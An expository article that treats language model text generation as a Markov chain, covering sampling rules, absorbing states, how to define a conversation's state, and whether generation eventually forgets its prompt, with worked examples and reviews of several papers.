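# Modelling long language model interactions as stochastic processes with absorbing states

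## Markov chains, absorbing states and how a language model produces text

A stochastic process is a system that changes over time partly by chance. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, becomes part of such a system when it produces text. Each small piece of output is chosen by a random draw and added to the input, which then affects the next draw. This randomness matters little in a short exchange, but its effects accumulate over a conversation of several hundred turns or a long unsupervised task. Some runs finish normally, while others might fall into repetition or into a pattern of behavior that sustains itself once it has begun. The usual mathematics for studying where such a process tends to lead is the theory of Markov chains, which A. A. Markov began in 1907, and especially its treatment of absorbing states, which a process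 can enter but never leave.

### From a context to the next token

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones, then corrects "word" to "token", which is a word or part of a word. English tokens mostly line up with words, but the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy comes to 27 tokens. The network takes in the context, meaning all the tokens so far, and returns a probability for each possible next token. In the textbook's example, given the context "So long and thanks for", the network assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

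To produce text, a program uses a random number to pick one token in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. It then appends the token to the context and runs the network again on the longer context. If it picks "all", the network next gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The chance that the sentence continues with "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 34%. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to turn model probabilities into text, explains that the loop usually runs until the program picks the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the text, so the length of the output is also random.

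Developers usually adjust the probabilities before sampling a token. The most common adjustment is to divide the network's raw scores by a number T, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) notes that sampling at zero temperature always gives the most probable token, while sampling at infinite temperature is uniform over all tokens. Always choosing the most probable token is also called greedy decoding.

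Two other rules cut tokens out altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so that the number of survivors grows and shrinks with the shape of the distribution. Here is what each rule does to the textbook's four probabilities, treating those four tokens as the whole vocabulary:

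| Rule | all | the | your | that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment (temperature 1) | 44% | 33% | 15% | 8% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 58% | 33% | 7% | 2% |
| Temperature 2 | 35% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 57% | 43% | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 48% | 36% | 16% | 0 |

Greedy decoding tends towards repetitive and predictable text, according to Wang and colleagues, and it can miss a good continuation that starts with a less likely word. Sampling from the unadjusted distribution sometimes picks an implausible token, because a real vocabulary has a long tail of them. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p sampling to address this problem. Most of the probability usually sits in a "nucleus" of between one and a thousand candidates, and top-p sampling discards the rest.

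A positive temperature never reduces a probability to zero, whereas top-k and top-p set some probabilities to exactly zero, as the formulas in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) show. The difference between a zero in the table and a probability of one in a billion is negligible for a single token, but over a run of unlimited length it can determine whether the process ever leaves a state.

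### Markov chains

A Markov chain consists of a set of states and a rule for moving among them, where the probability of each move depends only on the present state. *Markov Chains*, a textbook chapter, uses R. A. Howard's example of a frog jumping between lily pads, where the next jump depends only on the pad the frog is sitting on. The transition matrix lists the probability of each move, with one row for each present state and one column for each next state, so every row sums to one. The n-th power of the matrix gives the probabilities for n steps ahead.

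(Text from a language model fits this definition exactly if one takes everything in the context window, the stretch of text the network can take into account at once, as the state. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, work this out in detail.)

The chapter's first example is the weather in the Land of Oz, which never has two nice days in a row. After a nice day, rain and snow are equally likely. After rain or snow, there is a one-half chance of the same again and a quarter chance of each alternative. Six days ahead, the forecast comes out at 40% rain, 20% nice and 40% snow, to three decimal places, whatever today's weather. That spread of probability is a stationary distribution: one more step of the chain leaves it unchanged. A chain that converges to one stationary distribution from every start is ergodic. (That is the word Zekri and colleagues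 use; the textbook chapter has "regular" for chains like the Oz weather.)

Mixing time measures how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. It is the number of steps the chain needs, from its worst starting state, to come within a chosen distance of the stationary distribution. This distance is usually the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. In the Oz example, it starts at 0.8 after a nice day and falls to a quarter of its previous value with each further day, so the mixing time to within 0.01 is four days. A language model's temperature setting affects its mixing time. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model on a string of zeros and ones, with a context window of three tokens. It converged in about 300 steps at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2, but had not converged after a million steps at temperature 0.2.

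Many chains aren't ergodic, for different reasons. A recurrent class is a set of states that can all reach one another and that the chain never leaves. The three kinds of Oz weather form a single recurrent class. But having only one recurrent class doesn't guarantee convergence. In the Ehrenfest model of gas diffusion, four balls are split between two urns, and each step moves a randomly chosen ball to the other urn. The number of balls in the first urn therefore alternates between odd and even. If it starts even, it will be even after a thousand steps, so the distribution over states always depends on the starting state.

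Absorbing states are the more important case for long conversations. An absorbing state is a recurrent class with one member, so a chain that reaches it stays there with probability one. A state is transient if the chain can move from it to a state from which it cannot return. A chain with two absorbing states has two recurrent classes, and the starting state may well affect which one a run ends in.

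### A conversation with four states

Suppose a conversation between a person and a chatbot is always in one of four conditions. It can be normal. It can be strained, because of a misunderstanding, say. It can be finished, or it can be stuck, with the chatbot producing the same useless reply for ever. Suppose also that only the present condition affects the next one, which is a strong assumption about real dialogue. The probabilities for each turn are illustrative, and nobody has measured them:

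| From \ to | normal | strained | finished | stuck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| normal | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| strained | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |
| finished | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| stuck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The finished and stuck states are absorbing, and the normal and strained states are transient. Every conversation ends in one of the two absorbing states with probability one. A normal conversation has a 5% chance of ending on the next turn and a strained one has a 10% chance, so the probability that a conversation is still under way after n turns is at most 0.95 to the power n, which is below 1% by turn 100 and approaches zero as n grows. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* proves the same result for any finite chain in which every state can reach an absorbing one.

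We can calculate how long a conversation lasts on average from Q, the part of the table that covers moves between transient states. Its rows are (0.90, 0.05) and (0.30, 0.60). The entries of Q to the power k give the chance that the conversation is normal, or strained, after k turns. Adding these chances over all k gives the expected number of turns it spends in each condition. The sum is I + Q + Q² + Q³ + ..., where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Just as the ordinary series 1 + q + q² + ... adds up to 1/(1 − q) when q is between zero and one, the matrix series adds up to (I − Q)^-1, which is called the fundamental matrix.

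For this conversation:

- I − Q = [[0.10, −0.05], [−0.30, 0.40]]
- determinant = 0.10 × 0.40 − 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.025
- (I − Q)^-1 = (1/0.025) × [[0.40, 0.05], [0.30, 0.10]] = [[16, 2], [12, 4]]

The first row describes a conversation that starts out normal. On average it spends 16 turns normal and 2 strained before it ends, so it lasts 18 turns. One that starts out strained spends an average of 12 turns normal and 4 strained, for a total of 16. A reader can check the first total without matrices, since the expected length from normal should equal one turn plus the expected number of turns remaining, and 1 + 0.90 × 18 + 0.05 × 16 = 18.

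A conversation can get stuck only from the strained condition, with probability 0.10 on each turn it spends there, so its chance of ending stuck is 0.10 times the average number of strained turns. A conversation that starts normal spends 2 turns strained on average, which gives a 2 × 0.10 = 20% chance of ending stuck and an 80% chance of finishing. One that starts strained spends 4 turns there on average, which gives a 40% chance of ending stuck and a 60% chance of finishing. In matrix form, the table of absorption probabilities is the fundamental matrix times R, where R holds the one-step chances of moving from each transient state to each absorbing one.

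A bad start therefore doubles the risk of a bad ending while making the conversation slightly shorter. This effect doesn't fade with time. After a thousand turns, the chance that the conversation is stuck is still 20% or 40%, depending on how it opened. In the Oz example, by contrast, the forecast for a distant day is the same whatever today's weather. The four-state chain differs because it has no single stationary distribution. Any mixture of finished and stuck is stationary, so the mixture the chain converges to depends on where it started.

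Averages also don't show how widely the lengths of these conversations vary. From a normal start, more than half have ended by turn 13, but about 36% continue past turn 18 and nearly 6% past turn 50.

### Where, how likely and how long

People who worry about long runs of language models often run together where a run can end, how likely each ending is from a given start, and how long the run takes to get there. The answers can come apart completely. Changing a few entries in the table shows how, again with invented numbers and a normal start:

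| Change to the table | Possible endings | Chance of ending stuck | Expected turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | finished or stuck | 20% | 18 |
| Every change of condition is ten times rarer | finished or stuck | 20% | 180 |
| Strained turns to stuck with probability 0.01 and stays strained with 0.69 | finished or stuck | about 3% | 22.5 |
| Normal never finishes and stays normal with probability 0.95 | stuck only | 100% | 90 |

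Where a run can end depends only on which entries of the transition matrix are zero. An argument that uses only this pattern of zeros can therefore show that some ending is inevitable, but not when it will happen. In the last row of the table, for example, every conversation eventually gets stuck, but about four in five have not done so by turn 20.

*Markov Chains* gives a similar example from population genetics, called the stepping stone model. Each square of a grid starts with some colour, and at every step a random square takes the colour of a random neighbour. With probability one, the whole grid ends up a single colour. The probability that it will be a given colour equals that colour's current share of the squares, so no colour is certain to be the final one until it fills the grid.

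### The network and the process it drives

A language model produces text by running repeatedly, and its weights, the numbers set by training, don't change during a conversation. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt alters only the context and the activity inside the network. In a 2023 blog post, which Zekri and colleagues acknowledge as an earlier and less detailed version of their idea, Nardo distinguished the fixed network from the process of running it repeatedly. "Static GPT" is the network, which maps a context to probabilities for the next token. "Dynamic GPT" is the process of sampling a token, appending it, dropping the oldest token once the context window is full, and repeating. Nardo thought that alignment researchers had focused too much on static GPT, when people deal with dynamic GPT, and compared this to studying a computer's processor to understand the chess program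 running on it.

The comparison is partly fair, because the process contains no information that the network and the sampling rule lack. Each figure for the four-state conversation follows from its table, but only after some arithmetic. The row for a normal conversation has a zero under "stuck", so someone who read only that row would conclude that a normal conversation is safe, although one in five ends stuck. With four states, the calculation takes a few minutes by hand. The table for a real model has a row for every text that fits in its context window, so it is far too large to write down.

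## What should count as the state of a conversation

Whether a conversation is a Markov chain depends on how its state is defined. It is a Markov chain if any two conversations in the same state have the same probability of moving to each possible next state, even when their histories differ. If the histories still affect those probabilities, the definition leaves out relevant information.

People who write about language models have used at least four kinds of state: the last token, the full context window, the whole transcript, and a label for what the model is doing, such as "refusing". Here is how they compare for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048:

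| State | Enough to fix the next-step probabilities? | Can the process return to it? | Number of states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last token | No | Yes | 50,257 |
| Full context window | Yes | Yes, once the window is full | about 10^9628 |
| Whole transcript | Yes | No | unlimited |
| Behaviour label | Rarely | Yes | a handful |

### The last token

The last token alone can leave out information needed to predict the next one, as in the text of zeros and ones on which Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model. Each digit in that text is 0 if the previous three add up to an even number and 1 otherwise, so a string that opens with 100 continues 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. In this string, a 0 is followed by another 0 half the time and by a 1 half the time, and so is a 1. Someone who tracked only the last digit would take the string for a series of coin tosses, although the last three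 digits determine the next one.

In early 2023, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and collaborators proposed "semiotic physics", which would study the text a model produces as physicists study motion. They treated single tokens as the states and the elementary particles, and called the text so far a trajectory. Several readers objected. One said that the whole sequence should be the state, because with single tokens the process isn't Markovian and the mathematics becomes very hard. Another compared a token to one pixel of a film, and pointed out that how much of the past is needed depends on the text. The latest symbol is enough to describe a series of coin tosses, but writing out the digits of pi requires knowing how many have already been written.

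Kirchner replied that calling the token the state made the mathematics cleaner and fitted the geometric intuition that a moving object's state is where it is now, not the path it took. Kirchner would still call the present position the state in systems where the next step also depends on the direction of arrival. But in mechanics, the state of a thrown ball usually includes both its position and its velocity, because the position alone doesn't determine where the ball goes next. Similarly, if we add earlier tokens to the state of a text until they are enough to determine the next-step probabilities, we end up with the context window.

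The formulas in Kirchner's post condition on all the preceding text, so the name alone doesn't make them wrong, but it can lead readers to assume that only the last token matters. metasemi's *A note on semiotic physics* (2023), a follow-up written to explain the idea, says instead that the growing text "constitutes state, like the tape of a Turing machine", the idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a strip of tape.

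One of the objections would also count against treating the context window as the state. The critic said that a story might never mention the colour of a princess's dress, although the storyteller imagines it as blue, so the text is at best a rendering of the state. That is true of a human storyteller, but a language model computes its internal activity from the tokens in its context, and anything it stores between steps to save time could be recomputed from the same tokens. If the colour isn't in the context or implied by it, the network doesn't store it anywhere else.

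### The full context window

Nardo and Zekri and colleagues both take the contents of the context window as the state. Write T for the number of tokens in the vocabulary, K for the length of the window, and p(x | w) for the probability that the model produces token x when the window contains the string w. The chain then has these moves:

- If w has fewer than K tokens, it moves to w followed by x, with probability p(x | w).
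- If w already has K tokens, it loses its first token and gains x at the end, with probability p(x | w).
- Every other move has probability zero.

(The formula that Zekri and colleagues print for impossible moves fits only the full window, but their worked example follows both rules.)

The smallest interesting case has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. There are 2 strings of one token, 4 of two tokens and 8 of three, which makes 14 states:

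| Window now | If the next token is 0 | If the next token is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 00 | 01 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 00, 000 or 100 | 000 | 001 |
| 01, 001 or 101 | 010 | 011 |
| 10, 010 or 110 | 100 | 101 |
| 11, 011 or 111 | 110 | 111 |

A run that starts from 0 and draws 1, 1, 0, 0 passes through 01, 011, 110 and 100. The first two draws lengthen the string. From the third draw on, each new token pushes out the oldest. Strings in the same row of the table have the same possible next strings, but not necessarily with the same probabilities, since the network's output can still depend on the token that is about to be dropped.

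Each state has at most two successors, so at most 28 of the 196 entries in the transition matrix are above zero. In general there are T + T² + ... + T^K states, or T(T^K − 1)/(T − 1). Nardo's version has only T^K because it pads short prompts with a null token, so every state is a full window. The difference is negligible for a real model, since the shorter strings add only about one part in 50,000 to GPT-3's total.

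GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context window of 2,048 tokens, so it has 50,257^2,048 possible full contexts, or about 1.12 × 10^9628. Each takes only about 4 kilobytes to store. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's transition matrix has about 10^9632 possible transitions, compared with 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text. Almost every row therefore describes how the model responds to text that was not in its training data.

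The construction is exact if the weights and sampling rule are fixed and the rule uses nothing outside the window. For example, a penalty on words used anywhere in the conversation would make the construction inexact once some of those words had left the window, unless the state also listed them. Zekri and colleagues also prove that their chain has a single stationary distribution, under assumptions that matter a great deal for real models.

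### The whole transcript and the behaviour label

The whole transcript also passes the test, since it includes everything in the window. But it gets longer with every token, so a run never returns to an earlier state. As long as the text keeps growing, the chain has no recurrent class and no stationary distribution.

Nardo's example of a window full of zeros shows how the transcript differs from the state of the chain. Suppose GPT-3 has produced 5,000 zeros in a row and now produces another. The transcript grows to 5,001 zeros, but the window still holds 2,048 zeros, so the chain is in the same state as before. The model's next output therefore cannot depend on how many zeros came before those in the window.

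A conversation is a Markov chain if its state is the full transcript, but so is any random process whose state includes its entire history. The description is useful only when the state is small enough to recur or to be estimated from data.

Using behaviour labels as states keeps the chain small enough to estimate. A chain with the states "answering", "refusing" and "finished" has nine entries in its transition matrix, and a few hundred conversations might be enough to estimate them. But the chain is exact only if the probability of each label at the next turn is the same for every text labelled "refusing". As an invented example, suppose a model refuses again with probability 50% after one refusal and 90% after two or more. No single probability of refusing again is correct in both cases. Splitting the label into "refused once" and "refused repeatedly" makes the chain exact if nothing else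 in the text affects the next label, but in real dialogue something else usually does.

### When the window fills up

The window chain assumes that old tokens drop off one at a time, but two readers of Nardo's post doubted that this happens. One asked where anybody deletes tokens in practice, given that GPT-4's window of up to 32,768 tokens was longer than most people needed. Another pointed out that OpenAI's API returned an error when a request was too long, rather than deleting anything, so the developer had to decide what to cut. This reader's own software had the model summarise the oldest messages. But a third reader had often noticed deletion in long conversations with models whose windows held between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. Nardo replied that people would find ways to fill a window of any size.

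Nardo was right about that. Anthropic's current Claude models have windows of up to a million tokens, and in the company's documentation, *Context windows* still warns developers that growing conversations will eventually approach the limit. But the readers were right about what happens next. Anthropic's interface for developers keeps earlier turns in full. It rejects an input that is too long, and if the model reaches the limit while writing, the output stops.

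An ordinary chat ends long before that, when the person leaves. Adding one absorbing state, "ended", is enough to describe both cases exactly. Like the transcript, the chain then passes through longer and longer strings without repeating any, and then stops. The second rule above, for full windows, is never used, although all the long-run behavior of Nardo's chain depends on it.

Some products use a similar rule. According to Anthropic, chat interfaces such as claude.ai can manage the window on a "first in, first out" basis. Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API*, which covers spoken and video conversations with a model, gives a limit of 128,000 tokens, enough for about 15 minutes of audio or 2 minutes of video with audio. Developers can allow longer conversations by switching on a sliding window, which discards or summarises the oldest turns.

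Google's sliding window keeps the system instructions, though, which the developer sets for the whole conversation. If the instructions never leave the window, a run can't reach any state with different instructions. Each set of instructions then has its own chain, rather than being part of one large chain, and at least that part of the opening has an effect for as long as the run lasts.

Long tasks are now usually handled by compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how Claude writes a summary that replaces the older turns, while the most recent turns can stay word for word. The process can repeat when the conversation grows long again. The conversation can still be modelled as a Markov chain, because the summary is a random text whose probabilities depend on what is in the window. Compaction simply adds another kind of transition, from a nearly full window to a much shorter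 one. This lets the chain return to short strings, which it cannot do in the construction of Zekri and colleagues, where a window that has filled up stays full for ever.

If compaction starts automatically at a set number of tokens, the window's contents also determine when it happens. If the application decides, the state has to include whatever the application bases its decision on. Anthropic also lets developers run compaction while the conversation continues. In that case, the state also has to include the summary being prepared, because it will soon enter the window.

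Other products remove text by rule. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears the results of earlier tool use, such as the contents of files, once the context passes a chosen length. The cleared text need not be the oldest in the window, but a fixed rule that depends only on the present context still gives a fixed chain.

An outside observer may not be able to see the full state. OpenAI carries the earlier part of a compacted conversation forward in an encrypted item that is "not intended to be human-interpretable". Two conversations could look identical on the screen but contain different encrypted items, and so have different next-step probabilities. The process can therefore be a Markov chain on its full state without being one on the part that people can read. Hidden reasoning has a similar effect. Recent Claude models by default keep the thinking from earlier turns,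 whereas many older ones drop it, so the visible messages may be enough to define the state for an old model but not for a new one.

### Memory files and tools

A language model working as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task, often has information stored outside its context window. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude can create, edit and delete files that persist between sessions. Under the standard instructions, Claude must check these files before doing anything else and assume that its context "might be reset at any moment".

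Two sessions can therefore open with the same words and develop differently because their files differ. The window alone fails the test, but adding the files to the state may be enough to pass it. With the files included, a new session doesn't fully reset the state, because it begins with a short window but keeps the files. A mistaken note in those files could affect every later session until something corrects it.

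The standard theorems about finite chains apply only if the enlarged state also stays finite. Anthropic advises developers to limit the size of memory files and to delete files that have not been read for a long time. An application that did neither could accumulate files without end, and the chain might never return to an earlier state, as happens when the state is the transcript.

According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, users of the consumer product can read, edit or delete Claude's memory files in their settings, so the state can change between two turns without anyone saying anything in the conversation. Anthropic also says that Claude can search a user's past chats, in which case those chats belong in the state too.

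The state should include everything that affects a tool's results, if one can write it all down. For a program that runs on an isolated computer, one can add the computer's files and processes to the state. The result of a web search depends on what other people have published since the last one. In principle the state could include the whole web, but such a chain would be unusable. The practical choice is to treat the search results as random draws with fixed probabilities, which is an assumption about the world that doesn't follow from anything about the model.

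### The user

The state is easiest to define when there is no user. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had a model rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, and so on for 50 rounds. Each round was a separate call containing only the instruction and the latest sentence, so that sentence is a sufficient state.

Geng and colleagues then alternated between different instructions. The latest sentence was no longer enough to serve as the state, because the next sentence also depended on which instruction came next. The transition matrix therefore changed from step to step, which makes the process time-inhomogeneous. They point out that the matrix becomes fixed again if the state includes both the sentence and the position in the schedule of instructions. The same method works for a run that switches between two models, which they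 also tried. It works best when the schedule repeats. With two alternating instructions, the position has only two values, so the chain can return to an earlier state. It can't do so with a script of 50 different messages, because each position occurs only once.

Real users choose what to write based on what they have read and on reasons that don't appear in the text. The model gives one set of next-state probabilities for each message the user might send, so there is a family of transition matrices and no rule for choosing among them. The conversation is therefore a controlled Markov process, and its absorption probabilities are undefined until someone specifies how the user behaves.

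The four-state conversation from the previous section shows how much can depend on this. Suppose its probabilities for a strained turn, which stand in the middle row below, are an average over two kinds of user. One kind clarifies the request, and the other repeats it more forcefully. The numbers are again invented:

| What the user does when the conversation is strained | To normal | Stays strained | To stuck | Chance that a conversation starting normal ends stuck |
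| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always clarifies | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | about 8% |
| Picks one at random each time | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Always repeats | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 37.5% |

The chatbot is the same in all three rows. If a developer measured the 20% on a mixed group of testers, the figure would be correct for that group but badly wrong for a customer who always repeats the request.

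Enlarging the state can help here too, but it now has to include the user, who has goals and moods and remembers things that the context window has dropped. A user who mentions the first hour of a conversation in its fifth puts that information back into the context, so text the model has lost can still influence what it does. Nobody can write down a person's memory and intentions as a list of states. Researchers can instead assume that users respond to a given text with fixed probabilities and estimate those from past conversations, or they can have a second language model play the user. With a second model, the description is exact again, and the state is the contents of both context windows plus whose turn it is.

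## Whether generation eventually forgets its prompt

Once a model has written more tokens than its context window holds, the prompt is no longer in the window. The prompt may still influence the output, because the model wrote its first tokens in response to the prompt, the next ones in response to those, and so on. Zekri and colleagues prove that this influence approaches zero as generation continues indefinitely, if the model samples from the full vocabulary at a positive temperature and drops its oldest token at each step. The proof is short, but finding out how long the influence takes to fade is much harder.

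### The proof

Softmax, the function that turns the network's raw scores into probabilities, raises e to the power of each score and rescales the results. Since e to any power is positive, every token has a positive probability in every context, even where it would make no sense.

Now take any two full windows, each K tokens long. The model can get from the first to the second in exactly K steps by writing out the second one token by token, which pushes out everything that was there before. With a window of three binary digits, the route from 000 to 101 passes through 001 and 010, and its probability is

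p(1 | 000) × p(0 | 001) × p(1 | 010).

This is a product of positive numbers, so it is positive, and every full window can reach every other. The full windows therefore form a single recurrent class. Shorter strings are transient because the text never gets shorter.

Freedman proves in *Convergence Theorem for Finite Markov Chains* that a finite chain whose states can all reach one another has exactly one stationary distribution. The chain converges to that distribution only if it is also aperiodic. The Ehrenfest urn model doesn't converge, because the number of balls in each urn alternates between odd and even. A language model is aperiodic because, when its context window is filled with one repeated token, it can generate that token again and leave the window unchanged.

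The speed of convergence depends on ε, the smallest probability, over all pairs of full windows, of getting from one to the other in K steps. The probability that the chain is at a given target window after a given number of steps depends on the starting window, and g is the difference between the highest and lowest of these probabilities. If K more steps are added at the beginning, then wherever the chain starts, they take it to the most favourable starting window with probability at least ε, and to the least favourable with probability at least ε. The highest probability therefore falls by at least εg and the lowest rises by at least εg, so the gap is now at most (1 − 2ε)g.

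Repeating this for each block of K tokens gives the bound. After n tokens, the probability of being in any particular window differs from its stationary value by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete blocks in n tokens. The "− 1" allows for a first block in which a short prompt grows to fill the window. Since ε is above zero, the bound shrinks towards zero whatever the prompt was.

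GPT-3's chain is unusually well connected for its size. It has about 10^9628 states, but needs only 2,048 steps before any state can lead to any other. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Finite-State Markov Chains*, an ergodic chain with M states can need as many as (M − 1)² + 1 steps.

### The temperature experiment

Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model on a string of 40 binary digits, small enough to check completely. They prompted the model with every string of up to three digits to get all 14 rows of its transition matrix, then repeatedly multiplied the matrix by itself until the result stopped changing. How quickly this happened depended heavily on the temperature.

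A simpler chain shows why. Suppose a model has learned the odd-or-even rule behind the training string and breaks it 1% of the time at temperature 1, whatever the window. The least likely three-step journey breaks the rule three times running, so ε is 0.01³, or one in a million. The table counts the chain as converged when every probability is within 0.01 of its stationary value. The middle three columns are calculations for this invented chain, and the last is the experiment:

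| Temperature | Chance of breaking the rule | Steps to converge | Steps the bound requires | Steps the trained model took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | about 1 in 10 billion | about 41 billion | about 6 × 10^30 | more than 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1% | about 430 | about 6.9 million | about 300 |
| 2 | about 9% | just over 40 | about 9,000 | about 30 |

At temperature 1, the odds that the model follows the rule are 99 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises those odds to the fifth power, or about 9.5 billion to 1, so the chain repeats one pattern for billions of steps before moving to another.

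The bound greatly overestimates the convergence time in every row. A single broken rule can move this chain to a different pattern, so the true convergence time grows roughly in inverse proportion to the chance of a break. The bound depends on three consecutive breaks, so it grows in inverse proportion to the cube of that chance.

For a small chain, one can calculate the true rate from the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, which are the factors by which particular patterns of probability shrink at each step. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) fits small chains to conversations and uses the eigenvalue with the second-largest absolute value. It explains that the distance from the stationary distribution after n steps falls roughly as the n-th power of this number, so a value close to 1 means that the starting state affects the chain for a long time. The value is about 0.99 for the invented chain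 at temperature 1, but nobody can compute it for a matrix with 10^9628 rows.

### What the bound gives for a real model

For a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, ε can't be larger than T^−K. There are T^K possible windows, and their probabilities K steps after any full window must add up to one, so the smallest can't exceed the average, T^−K. For GPT-3 this limit is about 10^−9628.

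Zekri and colleagues use ε = 10^−6 to illustrate the convergence of their toy model and three large language models. That value is possible for the toy model but not for a large one. If every window had a probability of at least one in a million, there could be at most a million windows, but GPT-3's vocabulary allows 2.5 billion windows of just two tokens.

The bound guarantees nothing about any run that could physically happen. Even if GPT-3 had the largest possible ε, the bound would not fall to 0.01 until the model had produced about 5 × 10^9631 tokens. A computer writing a million tokens a second since the Big Bang would have produced about 4 × 10^23.

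This doesn't mean that GPT-3 forgets slowly, because the bound can greatly overstate convergence time. A model reaches the ceiling on ε only if all its windows are equally likely after K steps, as when it ignores its context and picks every token uniformly at random. After 2,048 tokens, that model's window contains only random tokens, so it has completely forgotten its prompt. The bound overstates its convergence time by a factor of more than 10^9628.

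Another difficulty is that the bound applies to one window at a time. There are so many possible windows that almost all of them have negligible probability under any distribution. Two prompts could therefore lead to entirely different kinds of text without changing the probability of any single window by more than 10^−100. A claim that the model has forgotten its prompt should instead use the distance defined in the first section, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of windows.

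A standard argument does bound that distance, by (1 − T^K ε)^⌊n/K⌋ for a run that starts with a full window. For the model that picks at random, this correctly gives zero after one block. But if the least likely token always had a probability of 10^−10 (an invented figure), T^K ε would be about 10^−10,852 with GPT-3's vocabulary and window, and this better bound would be useless too. Both bounds rely on the least likely route between windows, while a real run may forget its prompt through much more likely routes.

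### Measuring how fast a chain forgets

In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) proved separate results for fast and slow mixing, then measured mixing. They studied masked language models such as BERT, which predict a hidden token from the text on both sides of it. At each step, their procedure hides a randomly chosen token in a passage and draws a replacement from the model's probabilities. The passage keeps its length, and positive probabilities again guarantee a single stationary distribution.

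By their theorem on fast mixing, a passage of n tokens mixes in a number of steps roughly proportional to n log n if the total influence of the other tokens on each position is below 1. For BERT, they estimated this total to be 1.04 at temperature 10 and 0.94 at temperature 11, so the theorem applies only at temperatures above 10, where BERT no longer writes coherent text.

To test mixing in practice, they started two chains from unrelated passages. At each step, they replaced the token in the same position in both, coordinating the random draws so that the new tokens matched as often as possible. On RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the two texts usually became identical within 10,000 steps at temperatures above about 1.5 to 2. Longer passages needed higher temperatures. Mixing was therefore fast at temperatures several times lower than the theorem required.

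When two such texts merge quickly, their different openings no longer matter. Failure to merge within 10,000 steps is weaker evidence of slow mixing, because two chains can have the same distribution without ever producing the same text at the same moment. Sana and colleagues therefore also proved a lower bound on mixing time, for groups of texts that are hard to leave because every token that would lead out has a much lower score. This bound can be far below the actual mixing time. At temperature 1, one of their BERT chains stayed on a string of 15 full stops for 4,950 of its 10,000 steps, while the lower bound was only 0.014 steps.

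Chains also lost their original topic at temperature 1. For passages that began on food, a separate classifier's score for that topic fell from 0.83 to 0.04 after 10,000 steps. For technology, it fell from 0.85 to 0.15. An even split among the nine topics would give 0.11. But a change of topic doesn't show that a chain has converged. At the same temperature, some chains spent hundreds or thousands of steps on nearly the same sentence, and the opening could still affect which sentence that was.

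Sana and colleagues suspect that BERT mixes faster than their theorem predicts because its text soon becomes incoherent, and tokens in incoherent text influence one another less. If they're right, the chain would forget its starting text more slowly if it stayed coherent. The measurements don't apply directly to a chatbot, which only adds tokens at the end and can't replace earlier ones.

### Convergence is not repetition

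Zekri and colleagues' February 2025 revision of their paper keeps the theorem and adds the interpretation that reaching the stationary distribution should send the model into "a deterministic loop of repetitions". This doesn't follow, because the stationary distribution describes the spread of a large number of runs, and each of those runs can go on changing. In the textbook Markov chain for weather in the Land of Oz, for example, the forecast probabilities settle within a week, but the weather still changes from day to day.

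Their own proof also rules out a deterministic loop, because at every step the model has a positive probability of writing something else. Most of the stationary distribution may lie on repetitive text, but that would be a property of the particular model. A run can also fall into repetition long before its chain converges, and a loop that is hard to leave will usually delay convergence. In the invented chain, the longest repetition occurs at temperature 0.2, where convergence is slowest.

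### When the premises fail

The proof needs every token to have a positive probability, and greedy decoding, top-k and top-p all break this condition. In the invented chain at temperature 1, the favoured digit always has a probability of 99%. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 therefore keeps only that digit, and the chain splits into four recurrent classes:

- 000 stays at 000.
- 111 stays at 111.
- 010 and 101 alternate.
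- 001, 011, 110 and 100 follow one another in a cycle.

A run that starts in one of these classes never leaves it. With full sampling, the opening stops influencing the same model's output after about 430 steps. Removing 1% of the probability at each step makes that influence permanent.

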